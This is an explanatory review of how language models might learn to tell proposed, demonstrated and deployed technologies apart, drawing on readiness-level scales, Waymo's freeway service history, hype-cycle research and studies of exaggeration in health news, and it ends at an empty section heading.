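# Teaching language models to tell proposed, demonstrated and deployed technology apart

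## What counts as proposed, demonstrated and deployed

Technologies mature in stages. Someone describes a device, a laboratory gets a version of it to work, and if things go well, people use it every day. Research papers, patents, press releases and news stories cover all of these stages, often in much the same language. Large language models, which are programs that write by predicting the next piece of text, learn about technology by training on a very large body of such documents. People ask these models whether a treatment exists or whether a city has driverless taxis, and the answer is useful only if the model gets the stage right. Researchers have no standard test for this ability. The evidence comes mostly from related work, such as studies of hype and science news, tests of models on similar tasks, and experiments that probe or retrain models.

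A *proposed* technology is one that somebody has described, planned, predicted or announced, with no evidence yet that it works. A *demonstrated* technology has worked at least once, under stated conditions, in a laboratory, benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score), trial or pilot. A *deployed* technology is in regular use by its intended users, outside a test. The *maturity status* of a technology is the stage it has reached, for a stated use, at a stated date. Many of the hard cases depend on the use and the date.

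### The nine readiness levels

Engineers have a finer scale, the technology readiness level (TRL). NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* credits the first version to Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, who conceived it in 1974 with seven levels. The levels were formally defined in 1989, and NASA moved to nine in the 1990s. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* defines them roughly as follows. The closest matching stage is shown beside each level.

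| Level | What the technology has reached | Closest stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Proposed |
| 2 | A concept or application, still speculative | Proposed |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Demonstrated, if an experiment supports it |
| 4 | Components working in a laboratory | Demonstrated |
| 5 | Components working in a relevant environment | Demonstrated |
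| 6 | A prototype working under realistic conditions | Demonstrated |
| 7 | A prototype working in the actual operational environment | Demonstrated |
| 8 | The final system, complete and qualified by testing | Demonstrated |
| 9 | The final system, successful in a real mission | Deployed, if use is regular |

NASA also lists the evidence a technology needs to complete each level. Level 1 requires a peer-reviewed publication, most of the middle levels require documented test results that agree with predictions, and level 9 requires documented results from a mission.

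The levels match the three stages only loosely. Level 3 includes both proposed and demonstrated technology, because it covers analysis and simulation as well as laboratory work, and a technology that has only been simulated has not been shown to work. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Maturity*, which sorts the levels into five named groups, puts levels 2 and 3 together under "Concept". The laboratory also has an "unvalidated" category outside the scale for technologies that nobody has assessed or that lack enough evidence. A forced choice among three stages has no equivalent category.

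One successful flight of one spacecraft can satisfy NASA's wording for level 9, the highest technology readiness level. *Assessing Technology Readiness*, a guide from the US marine fisheries agency, NOAA Fisheries, instead requires that people use the system routinely. Only routine use matches *deployed*. *Appendix VIII* from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that some organisations tailor the definitions to their own products. Two careful raters can therefore easily differ by a level.

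### Where people dispute the borders

Pilots are the hardest to classify. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, merged three earlier AI readiness schemes into a single nine-level scale. They put pilots, field trials and beta programmes at level 7, complete and qualified systems at level 8 and sustained operation at level 9. On that reading, a pilot is a demonstration. Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, a report for the European Commission, are less strict. They group levels 7 to 9 together because all three involve a real environment, and describe the group as involving deployment or large-scale implementation. But when they sort the same levels by what a project produces, deployment starts at level 8. The stricter border suits most people who ask about a technology, because they want to know whether they can get it, and a pilot is usually open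 to a limited group for a limited time.

California law draws a version of this border for driverless cars. A testing permit limits what a company may charge the public while it validates its technology (California DMV, 2021). A deployment permit lets the company sell the service outside a testing programme. In April 2026, the state's motor vehicle department approved rules that require a manufacturer to test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for a deployment permit (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

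That line is very clear, but it only marks what is permitted. In November 2025 the department extended Waymo's permitted area to the entire San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, the company had announced no plan or timeline for service in the new areas. An approved drug that no pharmacy stocks yet is in the same position. Trials have shown that it works, but no patient takes it outside a study. Level 8, which Martínez-Plumed and colleagues read as certified and ready for commercial release, fits both cases well, and both are still at the *demonstrated* stage.

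In an example from *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (Lavin and Renard, 2020), a team shares a beta version of its software with target users at level 8. The 2026 scale would put that release at level 7. The difference doesn't matter when there are only three stages, because both levels count as demonstrated. Classification is harder when a company still calls a product "beta" although customers already rely on it every day. The label is then out of date, and the product should count as deployed because of how it is used.

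An announced product is proposed if the announcement is the only evidence for it. It belongs at level 2 of the scale. ISED Canada's *Technology Readiness Levels*, the Canadian government's version, describes applications at that level as "speculative", with possibly no proof or detailed analysis behind them. If the company has also published a test in which the product worked, the product is demonstrated, whatever its launch date. Press releases often mix the two, with last month's result and next year's plan in the same paragraph.

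### Why a status needs a use and a date

Whether collision-avoidance radar is mature depends on what it is used to avoid. NOAA Fisheries puts radar for avoiding collisions with ships at level 9, but radar for avoiding whales at levels 2 to 3, because researchers have tried it only in a limited set of environments, with mixed success. Two versions of one product can also be at very different levels. NASA gives the example of the space shuttle's fuel cells, which were at level 9. A major improvement to them would start at level 1, while the original design would stay at level 9.

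Waymo's freeway service shows how quickly a technology's status can change. The company began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of autonomous freeway driving. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides nationwide after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. At the end of July, Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that the rides were starting to return.

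On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November the state added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every market that had them. Its city-street service continued, with more than half a million rides a week by the company's count. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

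| Use | Date | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless passenger rides on city streets | 18 November 2026 | Deployed |
| Driverless passenger rides on California freeways | October 2025 | Demonstrated |
| The same | December 2025 | Deployed |
| The same | June 2026 | Demonstrated (service paused) |
| The same | 1 November 2026 | Deployed |
| The same | 18 November 2026 | Demonstrated (state ban) |
| Freeway driving with a specialist at the wheel | 18 November 2026 | Demonstrated (in testing) |

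Moving a suspended service back to *demonstrated* is a judgement call. It follows from the definition, since nobody is using the service, but a good answer would add that the service ran for months and explain why it stopped. Whether a service counts as deployed also depends on place as well as road type. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that, before the pause, Waymo allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas. Potter, writing the same week, counts 15 metropolitan areas.

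Because of this sequence, testers also cannot distinguish a language model's knowledge from luck with a single question at a single date. If asked on 18 November 2026 whether Waymo carries passengers on California freeways without a driver, a model whose training data ended in October 2025 would probably answer no and be right by luck. A model with data up to January 2026 would probably answer yes and be wrong, although its information is more recent.

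### Readiness levels for AI

NASA designed its scale for spacecraft, and it fits AI systems badly in some respects, because they depend on data and can perform worse when real-world conditions drift from those in the training data. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore rebuilt the scale for machine learning (programs that learn from data), with ten levels from 0 to 9, in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021).

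Level 0 is theory, and level 1 consists of small experiments on sample data. At level 2 researchers test the principle on simulated data or public benchmarks, and at level 3 they turn rough research code into a sound prototype. Level 4 requires real, representative data from the intended application. At level 5 researchers hand the work to a product team, a step many projects skip. Levels 6 and 7 cover product-quality code and its integration into existing systems. At level 8 the technology works in its final form under expected conditions, and the team runs tests such as shadow mode, in which the system processes live data without acting on it. Level 9 is deployment, with continuous monitoring.

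On this scheme, a record benchmark score is typically level 2 evidence, seven levels short of deployment. Vasquez and colleagues put benchmark validation at level 3. News stories about AI rely heavily on benchmark scores, so a language model's training text will contain many examples of this gap between benchmark results and deployment.

Two of the rules in Lavin and colleagues matter beyond machine learning. A system gets the level of its least mature part, and a change to any component of a deployed system sends it back to level 7 or earlier, which they call a "switchback". Maturity can therefore go down, and for software that changes every few weeks it should do so routinely. In an interview with Sataua, Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised a related problem about Waymo's safety record. The company reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers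 over more than 270 million miles, but its software and vehicles keep changing, so part of that record comes from older versions of the system.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues kept the nine levels and added a second dimension, generality, which is the range of tasks and conditions a technology has to handle. They used the research and industrial literature to rate a sample of AI technologies at several degrees of generality, and a panel of specialists reviewed the results. Narrow systems consistently reached high levels, while general ones stayed low. The same result had appeared in the first version of the study, *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* (2021).

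In text recognition, software that reads printed characters was at level 9. Software for free-form handwriting ranged from level 5 to 9, and software for deciphering ancient or badly damaged texts from 2 to 6. Timetabling systems for one kind of transport were at level 9, even when they had to reschedule in real time, while general-purpose schedulers were between 3 and 7.

These ratings date from 2022 and shouldn't be quoted as current, because general-purpose AI has advanced a great deal since, but the method is less dated. "Text recognition" can be given a level only once someone specifies which text. Vasquez and colleagues turned this into a rule for rating written descriptions. They rate each project at the breadth it claims. If the claim is broad but the evidence covers only a narrow case, the project gets the lower level that the evidence supports for the broad claim. A project that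 openly limits its scope is rated within that limit.

### Use and evidence are separate questions

So far the stages have seemed to follow a fixed order, with evidence before use. Drugs and aircraft mostly follow that order because regulators enforce it, but much software does not. Lavin and colleagues describe a common practice in industry in which engineers skip the intermediate stages and deploy a machine learning system directly. A product with many regular users can therefore count as deployed but not demonstrated, because nobody has shown that it does what its maker promises.

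Some raters have tried to measure the gap. Vasquez and colleagues cite case studies from the national security field in which commercially mature systems, at level 9 on the ordinary scale, scored as low as 1 on a scale designed for AI. The AI scale sets minimum thresholds for areas such as governance, data readiness and justified confidence in the system. A low score shows weak assurance around the product, which may still work perfectly well.

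Vasquez and colleagues withhold level 9 on their scale from any system that its makers have launched without provision for monitoring, and call such a system "qualified rather than proven". That rule is reasonable for an engineer deciding whether to depend on the system, but it would give a poor answer to a member of the public who asks whether the system is in use, because it is. It is cleaner to state both whether a technology is in use and whether it has been shown to work. A popular app with no trial behind it would be "deployed, effectiveness not shown", and the approved drug that nobody sells yet would be "demonstrated in trials, not in use".

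Wide use does produce some evidence about whether a product works, because it exposes failures. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues allow that if general use reveals flaws or safety problems in a level 9 system, its makers may have to withdraw it and raters may have to reconsider its level. Something similar happened to Waymo's freeway service twice in 2026. But popularity alone is weak evidence that a product works, and a language model that infers "it works" from "millions of people use it" may be claiming more than its sources support.

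### What a language model has to get right

Developers usually build a language model in two broad steps. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous collection of text by adjusting its internal numerical settings. Most of what it can later recall about technology comes from this step. In *fine-tuning*, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts or tasks, for instance so that it answers questions instead of continuing a document. The *training cutoff* is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. For later information, the model depends on text that a user or a search tool supplies.

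Getting a status right takes three separate abilities. The first is reading accurately, such as distinguishing city streets, freeways and supervised testing in an article about the freeway ban. The second is recalling a status from training when no article is available. The third is stating the answer with appropriate confidence, which here includes saying how old the information is. A model can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, it might read the article perfectly but report that freeway rides are running when it doesn't have the article. Better search would help with that failure, but it wouldn't help a model that misreads the search results.

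Two kinds of error recur. *Overstated maturity* means giving a technology a later stage than the evidence supports. A model would make this error if it read about Waymo's larger permit area in November 2025 and reported that people in Sacramento could now take a driverless taxi. *Outdated status* means giving a stage that was once right but no longer is.

An outdated status can be too high or too low. Saying in mid-November 2026 that Waymo's freeway rides are available puts the stage too high. In 2022 Martínez-Plumed and colleagues put cars that drive themselves under limited conditions at levels 5 to 7, in research, prototyping and testing. A model that repeated this rating today would put the stage too low, because driverless cars now give half a million rides a week. Newer information would fix a stage that was right at some earlier date, but it may not help if the stage was never right,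 because then somebody misjudged the evidence.

A model's confidence needs its own measure. *Calibration* is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often the statements are true. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 80% are true. Checking this takes many statements, because a single answer at 80% can only be right or wrong. Calibration alone is not enough. If 30% of the technologies in a test are deployed, a model that answers "30%" for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone tell which ones are deployed.

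The *Brier score* penalises both faults. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over cases, where the outcome is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower is better. Suppose that on 18 November 2026 a model gives 90% to "Waymo runs driverless rides on city streets", which is true, and 90% to "Waymo runs driverless rides on freeways", which is false:

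Brier score = [(0.9 − 1)² + (0.9 − 0)²] / 2 = (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41

Answering 50% to both would have scored 0.25, which is better than the confident model's score. If the model had stayed at 90% for city streets but dropped to 60% for freeways, because the service was new and had already stopped once, it would have scored 0.185. Lowering confidence helps most on the statuses that are likely to have changed. This version of the score handles yes-or-no statements, and scoring three ordered stages requires an extension of it.

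## Hype-cycle studies: how attention departs from maturity

How much people write about a technology depends partly on how exciting it is, and a technology can be exciting long before anyone can use it. The best-known description of this gap between attention and maturity is the *hype cycle*, a curve that the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995. The curve describes how expectations of a technology change over five phases. A "technology trigger", such as a well-publicised breakthrough, attracts attention. Expectations rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", then fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when early users report problems. Expectations recover along a "slope of enlightenment" as people learn what the technology is good for, and level off at a "plateau of productivity" when it becomes mainstream.

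The hype cycle's phases don't map neatly onto proposed, demonstrated and deployed, and only the plateau clearly means deployed. Gartner describes the peak as a time when product use is already increasing but there is "still more hype than proof", so a technology at the peak could be at any of the three stages.

Hype can also be true. *How media hype affects our physics teaching* (2023), a paper about quantum computing, defines hype as optimistic coverage meant to create excitement and puts it on a spectrum from well-founded predictions, through speculation, to the practically or scientifically absurd. "Quantum computers could one day help design drugs" is a fair description of a proposed use. A reader or language model that reduces this to "quantum computers help design drugs" treats the proposed use as an existing one.

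### Two curves added together

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) explain in *Semantic Web And Software Agents* that the hype cycle combines a bell-shaped curve of expectations with an S-shaped curve of maturity. Expectations rise and fall quickly because people copy each other's excitement and then discover the technology's limitations. Maturity rises slowly at first, speeds up as engineers learn more, and flattens as the technology approaches its limits.

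Gartner draws the curve without an equation. Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, supplied one for technologies that come out of basic research. They started from logistic growth, a standard model of populations and epidemics. The more papers a new field has, the more researchers it attracts, until growth slows as the field nears its maximum size. The total number of papers then follows an S-curve, and the number published each year follows a bell-shaped curve. They assumed that inventors draw on all the knowledge accumulated so far, so the number of patents per year follows the same S-curve as the total number of papers, after a delay.

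With expectations in place of papers and maturity in place of patents, and with both rescaled to a maximum of 1, the formulas are:

Expectations: E(t) = 4e^(−r(t − a)) / (1 + e^(−r(t − a)))²

Maturity: M(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − b)))

Hype curve: H(t) = E(t) + 0.5 × M(t)

Here t is time in years, a is the year expectations peak, b is the year the technology is halfway to its final maturity, and r sets the speed of both curves. The factor of 0.5 makes the final plateau half as high as the peak, the proportion Campani and Vaglio chose for their graph. Suppose, for example, that r is 1, expectations peak in year 4 and the technology is half mature in year 8.

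| Year | Expectations | Maturity | Hype curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

Expectations peak when the technology has reached only 2% of its final maturity. In year 8, close to the bottom of the trough, it has reached 50%. The hype curve is at nearly the same height in year 2, when the technology barely exists, and in year 10, when it is almost finished, so someone who knew only the level of attention could not tell those two years apart.

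In this model, the trough disappears when the delay between research and technology is short compared with the time research takes to peak. With different settings, the same equations can therefore produce steady growth or boom and bust, which makes the model flexible but hard to refute.

Expectations can also collapse without any change in the technology. *Opinion formation dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2019) models experts who share pieces of information about an innovation in a common pool. Every piece starts out enthusiastic, and the experts always examine the oldest one next. If it has waited only a short time, it returns to the pool as fresh enthusiasm. If it has waited long enough for drawbacks to come to light, it becomes sceptical and leaves the pool. Waiting times grow with the pool, until many pieces become sceptical at about the same time and the pool suddenly empties.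 The paper derives this result mathematically and does not fit it to a particular technology. It shows that slow checking is enough to produce a peak and a crash, but not that real hype works this way.

### What happened when researchers checked

The most direct test of Gartner's charts is Steinert and Leifer's *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (2010). They examined the 46 technologies on the energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009. For tidal power, solar panels and power plants that turn coal into gas before burning it, they also counted news articles as a measure of visibility and search requests as a measure of public interest. After comparing these counts with Gartner's method, they wrote that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to base the charts on a mathematical model. Three technologies are a small sample, and seven years is a short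 time for power plants to develop, so the study is better evidence against Gartner's method than against the general idea that excitement comes early.

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, reviewed the literature and looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own data. They found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports and suggested keeping the idea of hype but looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within ordinary models of how technologies develop. Steinert also co-wrote the earlier paper, and both papers rely on Gartner's own records, so this one is not a fully independent test.

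Other researchers doubted that hype takes the same shape in every field. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared the hype around internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than older superconductors need. They wanted a theory of why the shape varies between settings, because neither consultants nor academics had one.

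Campani and Vaglio tested their equations on organic light-emitting diodes, the technology behind many thin screens. They found between 8,000 and 9,000 papers with the relevant words in the title, and about 20,000 patents. Research took off in 1990 and patenting in 1995. Papers per year followed the bell curve reasonably well and patents followed the S-curve, but the combined curve had no trough. Several other fields, including giant magnetoresistance (an effect used in hard disks), gave similar results, with patenting starting four to six years after research.

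This is fairly good evidence that research interest comes before technical development. It is weaker evidence for the full hype cycle, because the trough did not appear even though the authors chose the settings that best fitted the data. Patents are also an imperfect measure of maturity. They show that people are trying to develop and protect inventions, and Campani and Vaglio deliberately left production and use out of their model.

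### How many technologies complete the cycle

Another way to check the hype cycle is to follow technologies from one year's chart to the next. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, did this in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) after finding no earlier attempt. The technologies on the first chart, from 1995, had varied outcomes. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became so common that people stopped noticing it. "Emergent computing" disappeared from public discussion. Speech recognition looked nearly mature but took decades longer to get there.

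The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of the technologies went from innovation through excitement and disappointment to wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that fell into the trough never came out. If both estimates are right, only about half of the technologies fell into the trough, because the four in ten that recovered from it make up a fifth of the total.

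Many of the technologies in that four-fifths became widely used without a crash. The Economist gives cloud computing, solar power and social media as examples. Web3 (a proposed internet built on blockchains) and the home 3D printer boomed and crashed, and have not meaningfully recovered. A language model needs opposite corrections for these two groups. If it assumed that every exciting technology is overrated, it would be wrong about cloud computing.

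These counts depend on Gartner's own placements, so they measure how often Gartner moved a name along the curve, rather than independently measuring attention or maturity. *Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen, 2020) has the same problem, since it calculates several rankings from 151 technologies on the charts for 2008 to 2017. A later paper on generative AI cites it as showing that most of the technologies passed through all five stages. That is hard to reconcile with The Economist's estimate, and Gartner's placements on the curve can't confirm that the curve exists.

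### Objections and replies

Researchers have no agreed way to measure expectations. Steinert and Leifer used news articles and searches, while Campani and Vaglio used papers and patents. Vicsek and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, analysed the content of 208 articles about AI in three leading US newspapers to find out whether the coverage expressed hype or disappointment. Counting articles gives an enthusiastic story and a damning one the same weight, but content analysis separates them. The two methods could put the same technology in different phases, and there is no outside standard for deciding which is right.

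David Gerard, a critic of technology hype, points out that the smartphone first appeared on the charts in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment, without ever having had a peak. Other entries disappear from one edition to the next, perhaps because the technology failed, became too ordinary to list or got a new name, or because Gartner moved it to another chart. Anyone counting how many technologies survived has to decide which of these happened, and the count depends on that decision.

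Gartner's placements of technologies on the hype cycle are judgements. Gartner says they rest on "deep research, surveys and conversations" with technology suppliers and its own clients. These people know the products well, but suppliers have an interest in how their technology looks, and outsiders cannot repeat the process to check the result.

Gartner does not claim that every technology on its charts will succeed, since it has a category for those that will become obsolete before they reach the plateau. But in describing its 2025 chart, it writes that a technology in the middle of the cycle "inevitably fails" to meet unrealistic expectations. Cloud computing counts against that claim unless expectations of it were never unrealistic. Defenders add that most charts show many technologies on one date, so a technology's disappearance from later charts doesn't prove a forecast wrong. CIO Wiki's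 *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology* repeats another defence, that the 1999 chart for online business predicted events well. One success is weak support for a method that, by Hashemi and colleagues' count, produces about 100 charts a year covering some 1,900 technologies.

### Generative AI and software agents

Research on generative AI shows how much the result depends on what a study measures. Truong (2025), in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, collected tweets that mentioned ChatGPT and similar products in the first 100 days after ChatGPT's release. A program scored each tweet from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). The average rose to about 0.37 around day 30, fell to about 0.24 roughly a month later and settled near 0.27 in the third month. Truong interprets this as a complete hype cycle, from the peak through the trough to the start of the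 plateau.

That interpretation goes well beyond the data. The average never became negative, and the supposed recovery was only 0.03 points. Tweets also measure what people feel, so they cannot show whether the technology had matured. Gartner reached a very different conclusion in a June 2024 report, quoted in 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*, which said that generative AI had "passed the Peak of Inflated Expectations". On Truong's reading, the public had already reached the plateau more than a year earlier.

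Falling enthusiasm for AI also didn't mean falling use. In August 2024, when The Economist wrote about AI losing hype, a Census Bureau survey found that 5.1% of American companies were using AI to produce goods and services, slightly fewer than earlier that year. In December 2026, Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported Census figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. The two surveys may define use differently, but a model that inferred from the disappointment of 2024 that companies were abandoning AI would have been badly wrong.

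Software agents, programs that act for a user with some independence, have had several waves of excitement under the same name. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen quote a 1996 paper that warned organisations that failing to invest in agents might be "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later its author and a colleague wrote that expectations had been too high. Interest returned with web services in the 2000s, and again with agents built on language models. In December 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that agents would take over the logic inside business applications.

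The usual history of AI largely leaves out the earlier waves of interest in software agents. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected 16 published illustrations of AI's history and converted each to a scale from −10, the depth of an "AI winter", to +10, the height of a boom. Most showed 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none mentioned software agents as a boom. Yet some surviving papers and articles from those years describe agents in much the same terms as today's. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen add that past disappointment doesn't predict the next outcome, since neural networks had several failed booms before their success in the 2010s. To judge a sentence such as "agents will soon handle your purchases", a reader needs to know whether it dates from 1996 or 2026.

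### From text volume to model belief

The hype cycle suggests a reason why language models might overstate maturity. The argument has four premises:

1. People write more about a technology when it gets more attention, whether or not it is mature.
2. Attention often peaks while the technology is still proposed or has only just been demonstrated.
3. Text from that period tends to make the technology sound more advanced than it is.
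4. A language model learns more from claims it meets often, and doesn't fully allow for when people wrote them.

If all four hold, a model learns too much from early optimism and will tend to place heavily hyped technologies at a later stage than they have reached. This is an inference, since none of the hype-cycle studies above tested a language model.

The first premise is close to true by definition, since researchers often use the number of articles to measure attention. But more text doesn't always mean more praise. In Truong's data, the number of tweets began to recover after day 30, just as their tone became more critical. The research fields that Campani and Vaglio studied support the second premise, although attention and adoption can grow together, as they did for cloud computing and solar power.

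Early text can also lead a model to underestimate a technology's maturity, which weakens the third premise. Press releases sometimes exaggerate, but many early articles describe a device as experimental and years from sale. If the device later succeeds, a model that relies on those articles will place it at too early a stage. The fourth premise concerns how models learn, which hype-cycle research does not cover.

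The best counter-argument is that later text corrects the record. Once people use a technology, they write manuals, reviews, complaints and repair guides. Few of these state that the technology is deployed, but all of them make it obvious. To get an idea of how strong this correction could be, suppose that in the invented example above, the amount of new text each year is proportional to the hype curve. By year 12, about 59% of all the text since year 0 would come from the first six years, when the technology was at most 12% mature. By year 20, that share would fall to about 35%, because the plateau keeps adding text. A model trained soon after the trough would therefore get much less of the correction than one trained a decade later.

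A technology that never matures has no plateau of later writing to dilute the early material. With only the bell curve, 88% of all text about it would date from those first six years. Some of the rest would report the disappointment, but interest has faded by then, and people seldom write follow-up articles about a product that never appeared. If the argument from text volume is right, models should therefore do worst on abandoned technologies, such as those in The Economist's count that never left the trough, and much better on technologies that are now commonplace.

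Researchers could test that prediction by choosing technologies with well-documented histories, counting the text about each one by year, and checking whether a model overstates maturity more often when early text makes up a larger share of the total. The comparison would have to include technologies with little early hype, to distinguish this pattern from a tendency to overstate the maturity of every technology equally.

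## Exaggeration between research papers, press releases and news

The argument from text volume relies on the assumption that early writing makes a technology sound more advanced than it is. Researchers can check this for a single article by comparing it with the study it describes. Most researchers who have done this studied health news, because a misleading story can change what people eat or which medicines they take. They found where much of the exaggeration enters, but only some of it concerns how mature a treatment is.

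### From the paper to the newspaper

The best-known comparison is by Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. They collected 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, then found the original paper for each one and any national news coverage, a total of 668 stories. Coding each set of documents took three to four hours.

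The coders looked for three kinds of exaggeration:

- *Advice.* They rated how directly a text told people what to do, on four levels from no advice to explicit advice to the public.
- *Cause.* Some studies had only observed that two things occur together. For these, the coders rated the main claim on a seven-level scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is low on the scale, "might increase cancer risk" is higher, and "increases cancer risk" is at the top.
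- *Inference to humans.* For studies of animals, cells or simulations, they noted whether the text presented the findings as being about people.

A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the paper did. The measure therefore misses exaggeration already in the paper, so Sumner and colleagues think their figures are probably too low.

Of the press releases where each kind of exaggeration was possible, 40% exaggerated the advice, 33% exaggerated the causal claim and 36% exaggerated the relevance of non-human research to people. News stories mostly followed the press release. When a press release exaggerated the relevance to people, 86% of the resulting stories did too, compared with 10% when it didn't.

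Sumner and colleagues summarise such differences as odds ratios, where the odds are the number of exaggerated stories for every story without exaggeration. For non-human research, the odds were 5.9 after an exaggerated press release and about 0.1 otherwise, which gives an odds ratio of 56. The plausible range for the true ratio is wide, from 15 to 211, because only 48 of these press releases received any coverage.

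Those 48 led to 115 stories. By rough calculation, about 40 of the 47 stories that followed an exaggerated press release repeated the exaggeration, while about 7 of the other 68 contained exaggeration that wasn't in the press release. So around six in seven of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated press release. Universities rarely issue a press release without the scientists' approval, and Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility for hype on the scientists, although journalists often get the blame.

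Exaggerated press releases that got coverage led to two or three news stories each on average, so a language model's training data that included them all would repeat the same exaggeration several times, in what look like separate sources. The argument from text volume would need this kind of repetition, but nobody in this line of research trained a model to test its effect.

Exaggerated press releases weren't clearly more likely to get news coverage. For causal claims, 57% of exaggerated press releases led to at least one story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

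### Did the findings hold up?

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) repeats the same group's earlier analysis on 534 press releases from eight scientific and medical journals, including *The Lancet*, *Nature* and *Science*. Exaggeration was less common in these than in the university press releases, but news stories again tended to follow the press releases.

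A third study, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, examined 348 press releases issued by the same 20 universities in 2014 and 2015. This time two people coded every document.

| Kind | Press releases | Share of press releases exaggerated | News exaggerated after an exaggerated press release | News exaggerated after other press releases | Odds ratio |
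|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Universities, 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Advice | Journals, 2011 | 23% | 46% | 25% | 2.4 |
| Advice | Universities, 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% | 0.7 (not significant) |
| Cause | Universities, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Cause | Journals, 2011 | 21% | 80% | 26% | 11 |
| Cause | Universities, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% | 24 |
| Inference to humans | Universities, 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |
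| Inference to humans | Universities, 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% | 27 |

The journal study has no row for inference to humans because only one exaggerated press release of that kind received any coverage.

The results are very stable for causal claims but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the definition of exaggerated advice is the reason. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease and the press officer adds a warning not to eat too much of it, the coders have to record exaggerated advice, even though the warning makes the message more cautious.

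They also describe a Dutch replication with 129 press releases. It found the same strong link between press releases and news, but exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage. Whether exaggeration brings more coverage may therefore depend on the country or the year.

The 2016 paper also examined caveats, such as a sentence explaining that a study cannot show cause and effect. To get enough examples, the researchers combined the university and journal data, for a total of 996 press releases and 1,250 news stories. Only about one press release in seven had a caveat where one would have been relevant. When a press release included one, the odds of a caveat in the news were nearly ten times higher, and the researchers found no sign that journalists were less interested in the story.

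The 2014 paper received a lot of publicity, so the group checked whether press officers had changed their habits. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) compared texts from the first half of 2014 with texts from the first half of 2015, removing the years so that coders wouldn't know the period. Causal overstatement in press releases fell from 28% to 13%.

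The publicity may not explain the fall in exaggeration in press releases. A similar analysis of the 2011 releases had given 19%, so the 2014 figure may have been unusually high, as the authors say. The fall in news stories, from 30% to 20%, was not statistically significant, but a fall of about that size would be expected if stories copy most overstatements from press releases and add some of their own.

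Research papers also exaggerate. Bratton and colleagues set aside about 40% of the 168 correlational papers because they already made causal claims. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) used a trained classifier on 81,132 conclusions from observational studies and found a causal claim in 31% of them. Training a language model on papers alone would remove some exaggeration but leave a good deal of it.

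### What random assignment adds

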